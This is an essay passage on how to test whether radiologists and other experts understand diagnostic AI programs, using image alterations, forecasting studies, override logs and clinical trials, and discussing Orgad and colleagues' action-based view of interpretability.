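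Changing the input can show whether an expert is right about what affects a model's output, as when researchers recoloured photographs to check the dermatologists' notes. Suppose a radiologist thinks that cables on a patient's chest raise a program's output. Researchers can erase the cables from 50 X-rays and, for comparison, erase a strip of the same size elsewhere in each image. If erasing the cables lowers the average output by 0.20 and erasing the other strips lowers it by 0.02, she is probably right. If both lower it by 0.20, the program is more likely to be reacting to the editing.

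*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) sets a similar standard for claims about a network's inner parts. Changing the part that supposedly controls a behaviour should change that behaviour as predicted and leave unrelated behaviour alone. The paper adds that a finding should hold up under different conditions, for example when researchers vary the inputs or retrain the model from a different random start.

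An expert who understands a model should also be able to predict its output without seeing an explanation. With an explanation on the screen, she may simply read the answer from it, since a list of factors that all point towards pneumonia practically states the output. For this reason, Hase and Bansal tested students on examples that the explanations had not covered. However, their students took the test soon after studying, whereas a doctor would need to remember for months what she had learned.

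A pilot for the third apartment experiment suggests that people can absorb a simple model. Participants who had seen the two-factor formula began to estimate prices close to the model's predictions before seeing them. But these were their own estimates of the price, so they may have been copying the model without noticing. A doctor who did the same with a diagnostic program would gradually stop being an independent check on it. Researchers can detect this by asking her for both her own diagnosis and a forecast of the program's output. If she has learned about the program without copying it, only the forecast should move closer to its output.

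### A study that combines the tests

One study could combine all of these tests. It would use two pneumonia programs that are equally accurate on ordinary X-rays. One would be sound, and engineers would train the other so that its output rises whenever an X-ray carries the marker of a portable machine. They would first check that the true explanations show this flaw, since radiologists can't learn about it from explanations that omit it.

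The researchers recruit 120 radiologists and randomly assign 40 to see only the programs' advice, 40 to see the advice with true explanations, and 40 to see it with false ones. Every radiologist works with both programs, in random order, without knowing that either has a fault.

1. She diagnoses 40 patients with each program, giving her own answer before she sees the advice. The researchers calculate her accuracy and d′.
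2. With no explanations on the screen, she forecasts each program's output for 40 new X-rays and gives her own diagnosis. Some X-rays are unaltered. In others, the researchers have added or erased the portable-machine marker. Each program is wrong about half of its 40 images.
3. Working alone, she writes down what each output depends on and whether either program has a fault. Assessors who do not know her group compare her account with her colleagues' and with the planted fault. Other researchers test each cause she names by altering X-rays.
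4. A month later, she forecasts the outputs for another 40 X-rays per program, again without explanations.

The most important result is how well the three groups forecast the faulty program's output in the second stage. If radiologists' scores typically vary by about ten points, groups of 40 would let the researchers estimate the difference between two groups to within about four points. That is much more precise than the estimates in Hase and Bansal's study, so a difference close to zero would be evidence that the two groups forecast about equally well.

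The researchers should decide in advance what would count against understanding. Suppose they choose ten points as the smallest improvement worth having. If radiologists given true explanations forecast only one point better than those given none, with an interval from −3 to 5, the explanations did not teach them much about the program. This holds even if they diagnosed more patients correctly and said they understood the program well. It would also count against understanding if false explanations improved forecasts as much as true ones did.

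| Diagnoses with true explanations | Forecasts with true explanations | Likeliest interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate, d′ unchanged | No better | The radiologists accepted more advice |
| More accurate, d′ higher | No better | They learned something about the patients |
| No more accurate | Better | They understood the program but did not use what they knew |
| More accurate, d′ higher | Better, and only with true explanations | They understood the program, and this may have helped them |

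A negative result would apply only to the kind of explanation in the study and to radiologists who had used it for a few hours. Repeating the forecasts after a year of ordinary work could show whether longer experience improves them.

### Evidence from ordinary use

Hospitals could collect some of this evidence without running a separate study. Before the software displays its output, it could prompt the radiologist to enter her own diagnosis and then her forecast of the output. The order matters because the apartment experiments suggest that guessing the model's answer can influence a person's own. To save time, the software could do this for a random one in 20 patients.

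When a radiologist forecasts a program's diagnoses, the most informative cases are those in which its diagnosis differs from her own. Suppose this happens in 40 of her first 200 forecasts, and she predicted 8 of those differences. In her next 200 forecasts, the diagnoses again differ in 40 cases, and she predicted 20. If she had always forecast her own diagnosis, she would have predicted none, so she has apparently learned something about the program.

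The hospital must also count the times she wrongly expected a disagreement. If that count rose only from 10 to 12 among the other 160 cases, her improvement is real, but if it rose from 10 to 60, she may just have become more suspicious. She could also have improved from watching the outputs rather than from the explanations. To test whether the explanations helped, the hospital could show them to only a randomly chosen half of its radiologists.

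When a radiologist overrides the program, the software could prompt her for her reasons. Some will be about the patient, such as a test result the program never received. Others will be claims about the program, such as "it is reacting to the pacemaker". Researchers can test these claims by erasing the pacemaker from the image, running the program again, and repeating this with other patients' X-rays. The child protection screener who noticed that missing birth dates had lowered a child's score made a claim of this kind, but nobody tested it.

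A log of overrides covers only the cases in which the expert rejected the advice. It would miss an expert who accepts a wrong output because she has misread the heat map, so the software should also ask for reasons in a random sample of accepted cases. Doctors may not answer frankly if they fear that a lawyer will read their answers. It would help to keep the log separate from the patient's record and to tell each doctor whether her claims about the program were correct, so that she can learn from her mistakes, which she cannot do with software that only displays explanations.

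### Are clinical trials enough?

This testing may seem unnecessary, because a hospital could rely on a trial showing that patients do better with the software even if nobody knows how it works, as in the earlier comparison with aspirin. Doctors can't fully explain their own judgments either, and the reasons they give afterwards may not be their actual reasons, so it would be odd to hold software to a higher standard.

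Those who take this view say the mistake with the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective would have been to use it to decide who needed care without testing it on that task. They conclude that hospitals should use each program only for purposes for which a trial has shown it works.

This is good advice, but a trial of the pneumonia model could have revealed the fault only by sending home patients with asthma. The readable rule revealed it without putting anyone at risk. Before a trial, understanding can show researchers which programs are too dangerous to test on patients and which groups of patients to watch.

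Trials are also poor at finding rare faults. Suppose a shortcut causes a serious error in one patient in 1,000. A trial with 2,000 patients would include two such errors on average, with about a 14 percent chance of including none. Two errors would lower accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the program could pass easily. An expert who suspected the shortcut could look for it by altering a few dozen images. But she could not look for a fault she had not thought of, and continued monitoring of results might find that one first.

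Trials are therefore the better way to decide whether software helps patients, as long as they test doctors using it and not just its accuracy. But they can't show whether the doctors understand it. Likewise, to find out whether a medical student understands pneumonia, examiners change the details of a case and ask what she would do, rather than only counting how many patients recovered.

### Judging explanations by the actions they allow

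Orgad and colleagues make a different objection, that "understanding" is too vague a goal. They argue that researchers should judge attempts to interpret models by the actions these attempts make possible. They define an action as a decision that is aimed at a practical goal and that someone would not have made without a finding about a model. They ask how precisely researchers describe the action and how well its effectiveness has been tested.

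The most direct measure proposed for doctors is whether explanations improve their decisions, their speed or how they rely on the model. Another proposal is to compare explanation methods with simpler alternatives. In the apartment experiments, one such alternative, a one-line warning about an unusual layout, improved people's estimates without telling them anything about the model. A hospital that wanted fewer errors might do better with such warnings than with explanations.

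Orgad and colleagues don't reject research that has no immediate use, and they acknowledge Bau's argument that nobody can yet know which methods will prove practical. They argue that looking at actions helps show whether a finding is true as well as useful, because a finding that works in practice is less likely to be an accident of one method of analysis.

That depends on the action. In the invented example, Explanation A led doctors to follow advice they would otherwise have rejected, and they got more cases right. It would pass a test based on better decisions, although it did not help them tell right advice from wrong. The standard that Orgad and colleagues set for claims about a network's parts would be harder to meet, because it requires a specific prediction about what will change and what will not.

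A successful action is good evidence of understanding when it would probably have failed if the person had been wrong about the model. Suppose an engineer concludes that a pneumonia program reacts to the marker on X-rays from portable machines. She covers the marker on every image, and false alarms among patients X-rayed in bed fall by half. If the program had been reacting to something else, covering the marker would have made little difference.
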